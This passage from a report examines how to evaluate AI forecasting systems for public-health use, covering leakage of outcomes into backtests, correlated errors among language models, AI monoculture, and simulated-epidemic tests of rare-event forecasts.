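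To test the formula, they trained two copies of an open-weight model on nearly the same text. One copy's text included news-style documents giving the outcomes of forecasting questions, and they removed the outcomes from the other's. A single document improved the Brier score on its question by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted too large a gain on the hardest questions, where the model used less of the information in the documents, so its figure of 0.49 for the pandemic is probably too high as well.

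Measuring leakage requires an outside reference. One is the date training ended. Legitimate knowledge should become less useful gradually after that date, while memory of outcomes should stop at once. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5 with live forecasts that ForecastBench had archived from related models, and found that its advantage dropped by 0.078 at that date (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124). A comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller drop that was not statistically significant. Another reference is a similar model that can't have seen the outcomes. Comparisons with such models found no significant leakage in five models, but could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10.

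Neither reference works well for COVID-19. No current model's training ended near the start of 2020, and a model old enough not to have seen the outcome would be far weaker than the one under test, so comparing the two can make leakage look larger than it is. Researchers can instead train new models only on old text. *DatedGPT* (2026) did this and found that the measured return from trading on news headlines rose from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) when it used a version trained on later text. Such a model can show how much later text helps, but its score is weak evidence of how a leading model would have forecast in 2019.

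### From "superhuman" claims to a careful backtest

*LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, a 2024 report by researchers at the Center for AI Safety and the University of California, Berkeley, based its claim on a test using past events. The system discarded articles that obviously contained information from after the test date. Paleka and colleagues object that some late articles will get through. Discarding an updated article also removes its original version, which might have misled a forecaster who had no leaked information. That autumn, the bots in Metaculus' live tournament still did worse than professional forecasters. Those bots were different systems answering different questions, but their results give little reason to believe that LLMs are superhuman forecasters.

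*AIA Forecaster*, from a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a much more careful backtest. On 498 ForecastBench questions from July 2024, the system's Brier score was 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.15). The system's lead depended on a final correction that makes its forecasts more extreme, but the system stayed ahead when the researchers applied the best-fitting correction to the superforecasters' forecasts too.

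To estimate leakage, the researchers had an AI judge review 4,411 search results, and it flagged 236. People then checked 502 of the results, including 81 that the judge had flagged. Only 16 of those 81 were leaks, and the judge had missed 9 leaks among the other 421. From this, the researchers estimated that there were 47 leaks among all the flagged results and 26 among the rest, together 1.65% of all the results.

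The estimate of 26 looks too low. Flagged results made up 16% of the checked sample but 5% of the full set, so the full set had more unflagged results for each flagged one than the sample did. If the unflagged results in the sample were typical, the judge missed about 89 leaks in the full set, and the total leakage rate was about 3%. *OracleProto* (2026), which describes another filtered backtest, reports leaks in 1.37% of 10,000 search results.

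Even a leak rate of a few percent can matter, because one page may give away the answer and each forecast draws on many pages. When the Bridgewater group tried a different language model, gpt-oss-120b, 17% of its searches leaked, affecting 57% of the questions. The model scored 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the market on the same questions, and *AIA Forecaster* calls the result "a mirage". The group thinks this model was better than the others at exploiting leaks. If so, leakage can put the wrong model first as well as make all of them look better than they are.

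For the main system, based on OpenAI's o3, leaks in search seem to have mattered little. Removing every flagged response raised an uncorrected score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question with at least five flags raised it to 0.1166 instead, an increase about a fifth the size of the system's lead over the superforecasters. These checks don't cover leaks the judge didn't flag or outcomes o3 learned in training. *AIA Forecaster* gives the end of o3's training data as October 2023 in one place and May 2024 in another. Both are before the test date, but OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, when many of the outcomes were already public.

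The group also ran a live test in August 2025 without showing the system market prices. On the 64 markets that closed within days, the system scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but there were too few cases to tell them apart. Without search, the system scored 0.361, worse than always forecasting 50%. These results suggest the system was good at using current news, since a system that relied on leaked answers should have done badly. They can't confirm that it equalled superforecasters, because none took part, and markets that close within days reveal little about slow-moving risks. The researchers caution that their work doesn't remove the need for human oversight of high-stakes decisions.

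### What a backtest can still show

Because leakage usually raises an AI forecaster's score, a bad result over many questions is more trustworthy than a good one. If the AI does poorly on past outbreaks that may be in its training data, a ministry has good reason to reject it. A result on a single crisis is harder to interpret. In a test set in December 2019, a 2% chance of the COVID-19 pandemic may have been a good forecast even though the pandemic happened, while a 90% chance probably reflected leaked information.

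Backtests also help developers improve a system. A developer who changes the search method but keeps the same model, questions and stored pages can learn whether the change helped, as long as the new method didn't also let in more leaked answers. Comparing different models is riskier, as the Bridgewater group found.

Before a ministry replaces anyone because of a backtest, it should ask for the score on questions whose outcomes came after the model's release. Someone should have written those questions before the outcomes occurred, and some should concern feared events that did not happen. The system should search stored copies of web pages, not the live web. Even then, using today's Google ranking to choose among the stored pages can introduce hindsight, as El Lahib and colleagues point out about one such archive from the company FutureSearch.

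The ministry should also ask what share of questions had at least one leaked page, because the share of search results with leaks may not show how many forecasts were affected. It should see the score without those questions, and a separate score for questions whose outcomes surprised the crowd. If most of the AI's advantage comes from surprises, it may be a very good forecaster or it may have seen leaked answers, and only a live test or a comparison model that hasn't seen the answers can help tell which.

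No current model can meet these conditions on COVID-19. A model released before May 2026 could meet them on the Bundibugyo outbreak if someone had saved the news, case reports and forecasting questions as they appeared. A ministry could start saving this material now, along with copies of open-weight models, and have a fair test ready after the next few outbreaks. To test forecasts of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, it would have to wait much longer or use simulated epidemics, whose outcomes can't be in any model's training data.

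## Measurements of how far AI forecasters err together

A ministry that can't test an AI forecaster on a real pandemic might average the forecasts of several, since three AI forecasts cost little more than one. But language models are often wrong about the same things, which limits how much averaging can help.

### Why averaging needs different errors

Suppose two AI forecasters give an outbreak a 60% and an 80% chance of reaching the capital, and it does. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The average of their forecasts, 70%, scores 0.09. The improvement of 0.01 is the squared distance between each forecast and 70%. In general, the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus their average squared distance from it. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) takes this rule from work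 by Krogh and Vedelsby in the 1990s. Two forecasters who both say 70% gain nothing from averaging, however good they are. An average forecast can also score better than its typical member but worse than its best one, as it does here, where the 80% forecast scored better alone.

Over many questions, the gain depends on the error correlation, *r*. If *k* forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their average error is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* times that of one forecaster. For *n* independent forecasters it would be 1/*n* times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasters:

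*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth 3/2.54, or about 1.2 independent forecasters.

| Error correlation | Worth of 3 forecasters | Worth of 10 | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.30 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Averaging more models can raise the effective number of independent forecasters only up to 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.77, even a thousand models are equivalent to only 1.3 independent forecasters. The formula also doesn't account for any bias that the forecasters share. If they all put the chance of war 10 percentage points too high, their average will be 10 points too high as well.

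### Three companies' models with similar errors

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro 2026). Spiro gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which come from three different companies. Each prompt contained a question and its background and asked for a single probability, and the models could not search the web. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 or 0) from each probability and correlated the resulting errors for each pair of models. The three correlations were between 0.74 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. All three models also leaned towards "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

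Spiro says the three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, but that is the limit for any number of such models. For three, the formula gives 1.18. Averaging them would reduce the variance of the error by about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent.

Some of these questions had resolved as early as 2019, so the models may have learned the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence. Without those questions, the mean correlation was 0.78, so leaked answers don't seem to explain the correlation.

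### How much of the correlation is chance

Forecasters who think independently can still have correlated errors, because they are all scored against the same outcome. Suppose three epidemiologists who have never spoken to each other each give an event a 10% chance, and it happens. All three have an error of −0.9, even if 10% was the best possible forecast.

To separate the two causes, let *q* be the best probability anyone could have given with the information available. A forecaster who says *p* then has an error of

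*p* − *y* = (*p* − *q*) + (*q* − *y*).

The first part is the forecaster's own judgment error. The second is chance, which is the same for everyone.

Nobody knows *q*, but the Metaculus crowd gives a rough limit on how large the chance part can be. Its Brier score on these questions was 0.084, which includes the crowd's own mistakes, so chance contributed at most about 0.084. The three models averaged 0.175. Chance therefore accounts for at most 48% of their squared error, and models with independent judgment errors would have shown a correlation of at most about 0.48. Taking out the chance part leaves a correlation between the judgment errors of

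(0.77 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.56.

The same calculation without the flagged questions gives about 0.62. Both figures would be higher if the crowd made large mistakes, because less of the error would then be due to chance.

So the models make similar mistakes, beyond what the shared outcomes explain. Part of the reason may be that they lacked the same information. The crowd could read the news, while the models had only the question and what they had learned in training. Web search should supply some of the missing information. These models are also several generations old, so the exact figure shouldn't be applied to the bots of late 2026.

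The 0.77 correlation can be used to predict how much averaging improves the Brier score, because averaging can't remove chance. The 0.56 correlation measures how similar the models' judgments are. An average of the three models' forecasts would score about 0.148. If their judgment errors were independent, it would score about 0.114, which is still worse than the crowd's score.

Spiro also compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among members of human crowds, and concludes that AI errors are three to five times as correlated. The data show that AI models share mistakes, but not that they share more of them than people do. Chance could account for up to 70% of a person's Brier score of 0.12 on these questions, so two people with that score could show a correlation of 0.7 without sharing any mistakes. The lower human figures probably come from a different kind of task. People who read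 the same reports also tend to agree. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025), which uses the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, notes that experts' predictions are often highly correlated.

### Many copies of one model

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured how much averaging repeated runs of one model can reduce error. They asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of 529 quantities, putting each question to each model about 350 times. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and the variation from one run to the next.

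Averaging removes only the variation between runs, which made up 9% of the error variance for the typical model. Averaging thirty copies of a model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the runs had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%. The copies answered separately but shared the same bias. All 15 models also tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, typically switching at around two million.

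In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, trade on the answers to quiz questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone, a difference well within the margin of error. With five to forty copies, the equivalent number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.4 and 1.5.

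Part of the cause seems to be preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the kinds of answers raters prefer. Begin and colleagues compared Tulu 3 models before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the larger one. The quiz is built around popular misconceptions, so it may exaggerate how often copies fail together.

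Neither experiment involved future events, and the models were mostly small. Running a good bot several times may still be worthwhile, because it protects against an occasional odd answer. But if thirty runs all give about 2%, a ministry has learned that the model's forecast is consistent, and little about whether it is accurate.

### Different models

Combining models from different companies reduces error less than the number of models suggests. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

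This measure uses only wrong answers, so two models don't look alike simply because both are usually right. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, though, so people would probably also agree more often than chance. Looking at which models agree is more informative. In the first set, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by only about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had a predicted agreement of about 74%. A ministry that replaces its models with better ones could therefore end up with less variety, even if it buys from more companies.

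Newer models with access to news also make similar forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic tested five models on 113 Metaculus questions from 2025. They compared the models' probabilities with one another, so chance in the outcomes could not make the models look more alike. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 made forecasts close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while Grok 4 and a model trained specifically for forecasting differed more.

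The 2026 football World Cup provided two live tests. In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models with web search to predict all 104 matches. The models agreed on the result in 76% of matches and were right in 63.9% on average. A majority vote was right in 65.4%, slightly less often than the best single model. Picking the bookmaker's favourite was right in 64.4%.

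In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) found that four models picked the same result in 92% of matches. The paper lists eight matches that all four models got wrong, but its accuracy figures imply at least 25. The models' probabilities also correlated with the betting odds at 0.97 to 0.99.

The models forecast almost as well as the betting odds, so this agreement doesn't show that they judged badly. On a version of the Brier score for three possible results, where lower is better, the odds scored 0.469 and the models between 0.471 and 0.483. Nearly all of the models' error could have been due to chance, in which case taking a vote among them would correct almost none of it. Such close agreement would be less reassuring for a new disease, where there are no betting odds to compare the models with.

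### When many institutions make the same mistake

AI monoculture means that many institutions rely on the same AI model, or on models that make the same errors. Suppose ten health ministries each have a 20% chance of missing the signs of an epidemic. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss the signs is about one in ten million. If they all use the same AI forecast, that chance is 20%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the chance is about 5% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes.

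In each of the three cases, two ministries would be unprepared on average. If only two countries run out of vaccine, the other eight can lend them some, but if all ten run out, they have to bid against one another. No ministry could detect the risk of a shared shortage by checking its own Brier score, because its record would look equally good in all three cases.

Financial regulators have a similar worry. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, warned about dependence on a few AI suppliers and correlated behaviour in markets. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) cites this warning and adds that the number of models in use doesn't measure diversity. Prices depend only on the models that trade, and describing the same event differently can change which ones do.

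Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, recorded daily buy or sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, the calls were all "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after the market had fallen. Zhang calculates an error correlation of 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent voters.

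That figure overstates how alike the models are. Three models that all make a "buy" call must be right or wrong together, and Zhang left out cases where any of them made no call. More than a quarter of DeepSeek's calls were "sell", but most of these were left out because at least one of the other models had made no call. Even so, the models were almost as unanimous after a fall as before it, and investors who relied on all three would have got very few warnings.

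Letting each institution choose its own model may not prevent shared errors. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each of which picked a model at random to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with an expected 0.3% if employers had ranked applicants at random. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so shared error may not explain every rejection. Similarly, if ten ministries all issue no epidemic warning, they may all be wrong or there may be no threat.

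It is less clear whether AI errors have already spread to human forecasters. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the three models' later forecasts, but they also moved towards the truth, as forecasts usually do when news arrives. After accounting for that, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%.

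The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, so this result is not evidence that AI had no influence. It does suggest that any influence was small in early 2023, when few forecasters could have been using AI tools for long. It can't show what has happened since, and many people on Metaculus now use language models in their research.

### Choosing models that disagree

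The simplest way to reduce shared errors is to combine models from different families. In experiments by Begin and colleagues, the correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for models from different families. At those correlations, ten copies of one model are equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten models from different families are equivalent to 2.2. Telling ten copies to play different roles, such as a sceptic or a subject expert, takes almost no effort and reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without any detectable loss of accuracy.

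Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among their five models. The best combination used the specially trained model twice and Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 once each. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but removing it lowered the score most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because each could replace the other. The researchers chose and scored the combination on the same 113 questions, without confidence intervals, so the exact gains are uncertain.

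*Two Heads Are Better Than One* tests a similar idea on ForecastBench. In 11 of 16 groups of models, a pair of weaker models did at least as well as the strongest model in the group. Each group had about 70 pairs, so some of those results may be luck. Adding more models to a pair did not consistently help.

Using a variety of models can't make up for a large difference in accuracy. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of a single model, but no mixture did better than the best model. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, the average of all 20 models did worse than the best one, and Metaculus' team of all 274 bots did worse than its best ten. A ministry should therefore start with a few accurate models and choose among them partly by how often they disagree.

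### Giving each model different evidence

If several models read the same misleading article, they may all make the same mistake. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tried to prevent this with a system called InfoDelphi. It gives every copy of a model the same half of the documents on a question and divides the rest among the copies. The copies then exchange arguments and the documents behind them, but not their probabilities, because seeing a probability might sway the other copies without giving them a reason to change their forecasts.

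On sets of 250 and 231 past questions, InfoDelphi's Brier scores were 13% and 18% better than the best rival method's. Li and colleagues tuned the system's final correction on the first set, which may have inflated the 13% improvement, but they applied it unchanged to the second. Most of the benefit from discussion disappeared when every copy received all the documents.

Only telling models to use different sources does less to make their forecasts differ. In *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting*, Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann (2026) told one copy of Gemini 3.1 Pro to rely on statistics and another to rely on news during the World Cup. Each copy named the three most likely scores for each of 56 matches, and in 50 matches the two lists shared at least two scores. A third copy criticised both forecasts and a fourth combined them, but the combined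 forecasts were no better than those of the copy that relied on news. Both of the first two copies could search the web, so only their prompts kept the two kinds of evidence apart. A ministry that wants separate forecasts should control which documents each model receives.

### Letting the models talk

Discussion can help a group pool what its members know or make them agree on a mistake. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested the effect of discussion on forecasts by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 202 Metaculus questions. Models in groups of three first made separate forecasts. Each model then read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and could revise its own. Log loss is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

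| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Different models improved by about 4%, while copies of the same model did not improve. The evidence is weak because Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the p-value of 0.017 would miss the usual threshold after that correction. Dividing the information among the models made little difference, but the extra information had not detectably improved their first forecasts. This experiment therefore can't show whether sharing useful evidence would help.

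Some of the benefit of discussion between models may come from each model reconsidering its answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), groups of models answered 4,900 exam questions. Their majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the models read one another's reasoning or reconsidered alone, though reading the reasoning used 57% more text. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced the spread of their answers by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. An official who saw only the final answers would read the close agreement as confidence. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment on misinformation in which agents with more connections agreed faster but were more likely to settle confidently on a wrong answer.

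A ministry that lets its models discuss a question should therefore keep their first forecasts. If those ranged from 1% to 20% and the final forecasts are all 4%, the original range is a better guide to the models' uncertainty.

### Getting human forecasts first

People can add variety even when they are less accurate than AI. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Abels and Lenaerts examined groups of 2 to 16 members. Groups that mixed people and language models did better than groups of only people or only language models. The models were more accurate individually, but the people differed more from one another.

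That benefit may shrink if people see the AI's answer first. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) warns that AI advice can suppress insights that only one person has and make a group's views more alike. The ministry's epidemiologists should therefore write down their own probability before they see the AI's forecast. They can revise it afterwards, as long as the ministry keeps the original for averaging and measuring the error correlation.

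Human forecasts made separately from the models may still share some of their errors, because models learn from what people write. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, the Metaculus crowd tended to overestimate the same kinds of events as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subjects. Five data points are too few to rely on, and the pattern disappeared in later questions. Independent human forecasts are also harder to get than they were in 2022. An epidemiologist who has asked a chatbot about the outbreak may have absorbed its view without seeing its probability, so the ministry should record which AI tools she used as well as her forecast.

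## Rare and extreme outcomes: simulated epidemics and past crises

Even after averaging several well-chosen forecasts, a ministry can't easily find out whether the resulting 1% should have been 0.1%. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1%, and one forecaster says 1% while another says 0.1%. As the first section showed, the accurate forecaster's average lead in Brier score is tiny, at 0.000081 per question. Its standard deviation is 0.00179, because the lead is about 0.018 when the event happens and −0.0001 when it doesn't. For the average lead to equal two standard errors, a tester needs

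(2 × 0.00179 / 0.000081)² ≈ 2,000

independent questions. With the logarithmic score, the average lead is 0.0141 and the standard deviation is 0.230, which gives about 1,100 questions. Even then, the accurate forecaster has only about an even chance of leading by two standard errors. For an 80% chance, the tester would need about twice as many questions.

Tournaments have far fewer questions than this. FutureEval has 99 shared questions a season, so it would need about twenty seasons to reach 2,000, even if every question concerned a separate 1% risk. With 100 such questions, there is a 37% chance that no disaster happens in a season, and a forecaster who said 0.1% would then score better than one who correctly said 1%. A tournament record is therefore weak evidence of anyone's skill at small probabilities.

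### Running the same world many times

Researchers can make up for the shortage of real disasters by simulating them. They save a simulated world and run it forward 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster happens in ten of those runs, its chance was about 1%, and they can compare a forecast with that figure instead of with a single yes-or-no outcome. With 1,000 runs, they can estimate a 1% chance to within about 0.6 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 0.1%.

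The Forecasting Research Institute's simulated benchmark began with Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-played civilizations settle land, trade and fight. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the first version, which ran each game forward only once. A language model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts, for example, how much money a civilization will have at turn 240. With well-calibrated forecasts, one treasury in ten would end below the forecast's 10th percentile, but at the longest horizons about half did. People may be no better at this. In a pilot, the average forecast of ten people on 24 questions did about as well as spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

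### When more capable models forecast worse

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, used this game and several other datasets to test whether more capable models are better at forecasting extremes. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and added a weaker one for some of the data. They ranked the models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Each model gave five percentiles for each quantity. The 90th percentile, for example, is the value the outcome should fall below nine times in ten.

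They scored the percentiles with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS equals the sum of the Brier scores for every possible threshold, such as "more than 1,000 cases" and "more than 1,001 cases". The table shows the rank correlation between capability and accuracy. A positive number means that more capable models forecast better.

| Data | How far ahead | Correlation | 95% interval |
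|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy game | 210 turns | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| 50 simulated epidemics | Up to 210 days | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line growth, then a drop | Up to 210 steps | +0.61 | 0.30 to 0.82 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices in 19 US cities from 2006 | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
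| US measles, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 | 0.33 to 0.85 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

In the game, as with measles, more capable models did better at short range (a correlation of +0.67 at 30 turns) and worse at long range. The reversal was strongest for treasuries, which fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of games. With treasuries excluded, the correlation at 210 turns was −0.26 and no longer statistically significant.

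The simulated epidemics show more clearly what went wrong. They come from the standard SIR model, which divides a population of *N* people into *S* susceptible, *I* infected and *R* recovered. Each day,

new infections = *βSI*/*N* and recoveries = *γI*,

where *β* is the transmission rate and *γ* the recovery rate. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a simulated public-health measure cut *β* by 30% to 70%, and cases peaked and fell. The language models saw only the first 60 days, as a list of numbers with no explanation.

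Exponential growth is dangerous to extrapolate. If cases double every week, 210 days of the same growth multiplies them by about a billion. The more capable models followed the growth more closely and raised the top of their forecast range to match, but left the bottom about where it was. They did better than weaker models on straight-line growth with a similar drop, even when the drop was permanent, so a sudden fall doesn't cause the reversal by itself. Merrill and colleagues did not test exponential growth that continues, where the higher forecasts might have been right.

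An experiment with Meta's Llama 3.1 suggests that both a model's size and its later training contribute to large forecasting errors. On 100 simulated epidemics, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It never did so on straight-line growth. The larger assistant's median error was about 23,000 cases, but its mean error was about 10⁵⁴ because some forecasts were impossibly high. A ministry combining several such forecasts should use the median, since a single extreme forecast can make the mean useless.

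### How far the real data support this

Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth had already ended. This is a reasonable way to look for the weakness, but it can't show how often the weakness would matter, because any forecaster who expects growth to continue will score badly on a set of booms that all ended.

The measles data are better because they cover all 1,339 seasons with usable records, whether severe or mild. The result is fairly fragile, though. Without the three models from Mistral, the correlation at 16 weeks shrinks to −0.20, which could easily be chance. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

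The models also had to forecast from unlabelled numbers, whereas a ministry would tell them what the numbers measured. Adding a sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease weakened the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Giving the models the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, but they may simply have remembered what happened in 2020.

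For hyperinflation, labels made no difference, although models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise them, but it still followed the trend and gave percentiles about seven million times too high. So an official can't assume that a model's forecast accounts for a risk just because its explanation mentions it.

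### What a single threshold hides

More capable models did better on the game's yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of +0.45 between capability and performance. To check that the type of question wasn't responsible, Merrill and colleagues converted the models' percentiles into probabilities of passing a threshold. For the four quantities that often fall, the correlation between capability and performance on the same forecasts was +0.50 by Brier score and −0.51 by CRPS.

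In an invented example, a measles season ends with 3,000 cases. A cautious model had given a 20% chance of more than 2,000 cases and put the 90th percentile at 2,500. A bolder model had given a 60% chance and put the 90th percentile at 1 million. On the 2,000-case threshold, the bolder model has a much better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.64. CRPS can be approximated by averaging a penalty for each percentile. For the 90th, the penalty is 0.9 for each case the forecast is too low and 0.1 for each case it is too high, which gives 450 for the cautious model and 99,700 for the bolder one.

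On the measles data, more capable models had better Brier scores at all nine thresholds tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of actual outcomes. Their worse CRPS must therefore come mainly from thresholds higher than most seasons reached. Such errors would not matter to a ministry that only needs to know whether cases will pass 2,000, but a ministry that ordered vaccine in proportion to the forecast's 90th percentile would waste a lot of money.

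At 16 weeks, the models' upper limits for measles were usually too low. Only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have. More capable models came closer to 90%. They missed fewer large outbreaks but made some enormous overestimates. The paper's subtitle, *More Capable Language Models Make Worse Forecasts When It Matters Most*, therefore goes too far. For a ministry worried about running out of hospital beds, missing a large outbreak may matter more than overestimating one.

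### Newer models

A second paper called *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, November 2026) tested 24 models, including the more recent Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol. It added a city simulator and a disease simulator to the strategy game and ran each world forward 1,000 times. This time, more capable models gave better distributions in all three settings.

In the strategy game, the correlation was +0.59 and was positive at every horizon up to 150 turns. In May it had been −0.36 at 150 turns. The November paper doesn't explain the change. One likely reason is that its questions about quantities left out treasuries, where the reversal had been strongest. The set of models also changed, and each question was scored against 1,000 outcomes instead of one.

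The disease simulator followed towns of 5,000 people, and the models received the disease's characteristics and the case counts up to day 20. More capable models forecast later infections better, with a correlation of +0.75 without vaccination and +0.67 with it. The known population of 5,000 also left little room for extrapolating growth too far. But only 7 of the 24 models did better than a simple SIR calculation using only the same information, which an epidemiologist could do in a spreadsheet.

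The newer results confirm that upper limits tend to be too low. At most a quarter of outcomes should exceed a forecast's 75th percentile, but 56% exceeded it at 150 turns in the strategy game, and 82% exceeded it at 20 weeks on the same measles data as before.

By contrast, the models overestimated small probabilities. In 940 questions about the simulated cities, the events had true chances of 5% or less, averaging 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. No model beat a constant forecast of 5%, although that comparison is slightly unfair because the 5% was chosen with knowledge of the range of true chances. More capable models overestimated less. Still, a ministry that relied on these forecasts to protect any city with a risk above 1% would have paid for a lot of unnecessary protection.

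Good results on rare events may also come from a habit of giving low probabilities. In the strategy game, Claude Sonnet 5 did best on the rare events but third worst on events with chances between 5% and 95%. Models also gave low probabilities to events that were almost certain to happen. An AI with this habit would score well on a test of only rare events, so the test should include common ones too.

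Accuracy also depends on how the questions are asked. In a trial with eight models, the average error on rare city events was more than twice as large when each prompt contained one question as when it contained 50. GPT-5 Mini answered exactly 65%, a number used as an example in the instructions, on about a quarter of the single-question prompts.

Neither study let models search the web, so neither is a direct test of the best AI forecasters. Search could supply useful information, such as a town's population or an epidemiologist's model, but also alarming headlines. Researchers can't fully test the effect of search in an invented world, because the web has no news about it. Longer reasoning may not fix the models' errors. When Merrill and colleagues turned it on for three of the most capable models, the models' measles errors at 16 and 20 weeks barely changed. Both studies come from the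 same institute, and no outside group seems to have replicated them yet.

### Asking for whole distributions and scoring the extremes

The simplest improvement is to ask for a distribution of possible case numbers as well as the chance of passing one threshold. An official can then see a 90th percentile of 1 million cases and ask where it came from. But five percentiles that stop at the 90th give no information about a 1% risk. There is also no standard correction for upper percentiles that are too low. In the strategy game, only 8% of outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile on questions about building world wonders, when 25% should have, so raising every upper percentile would have made those forecasts worse.

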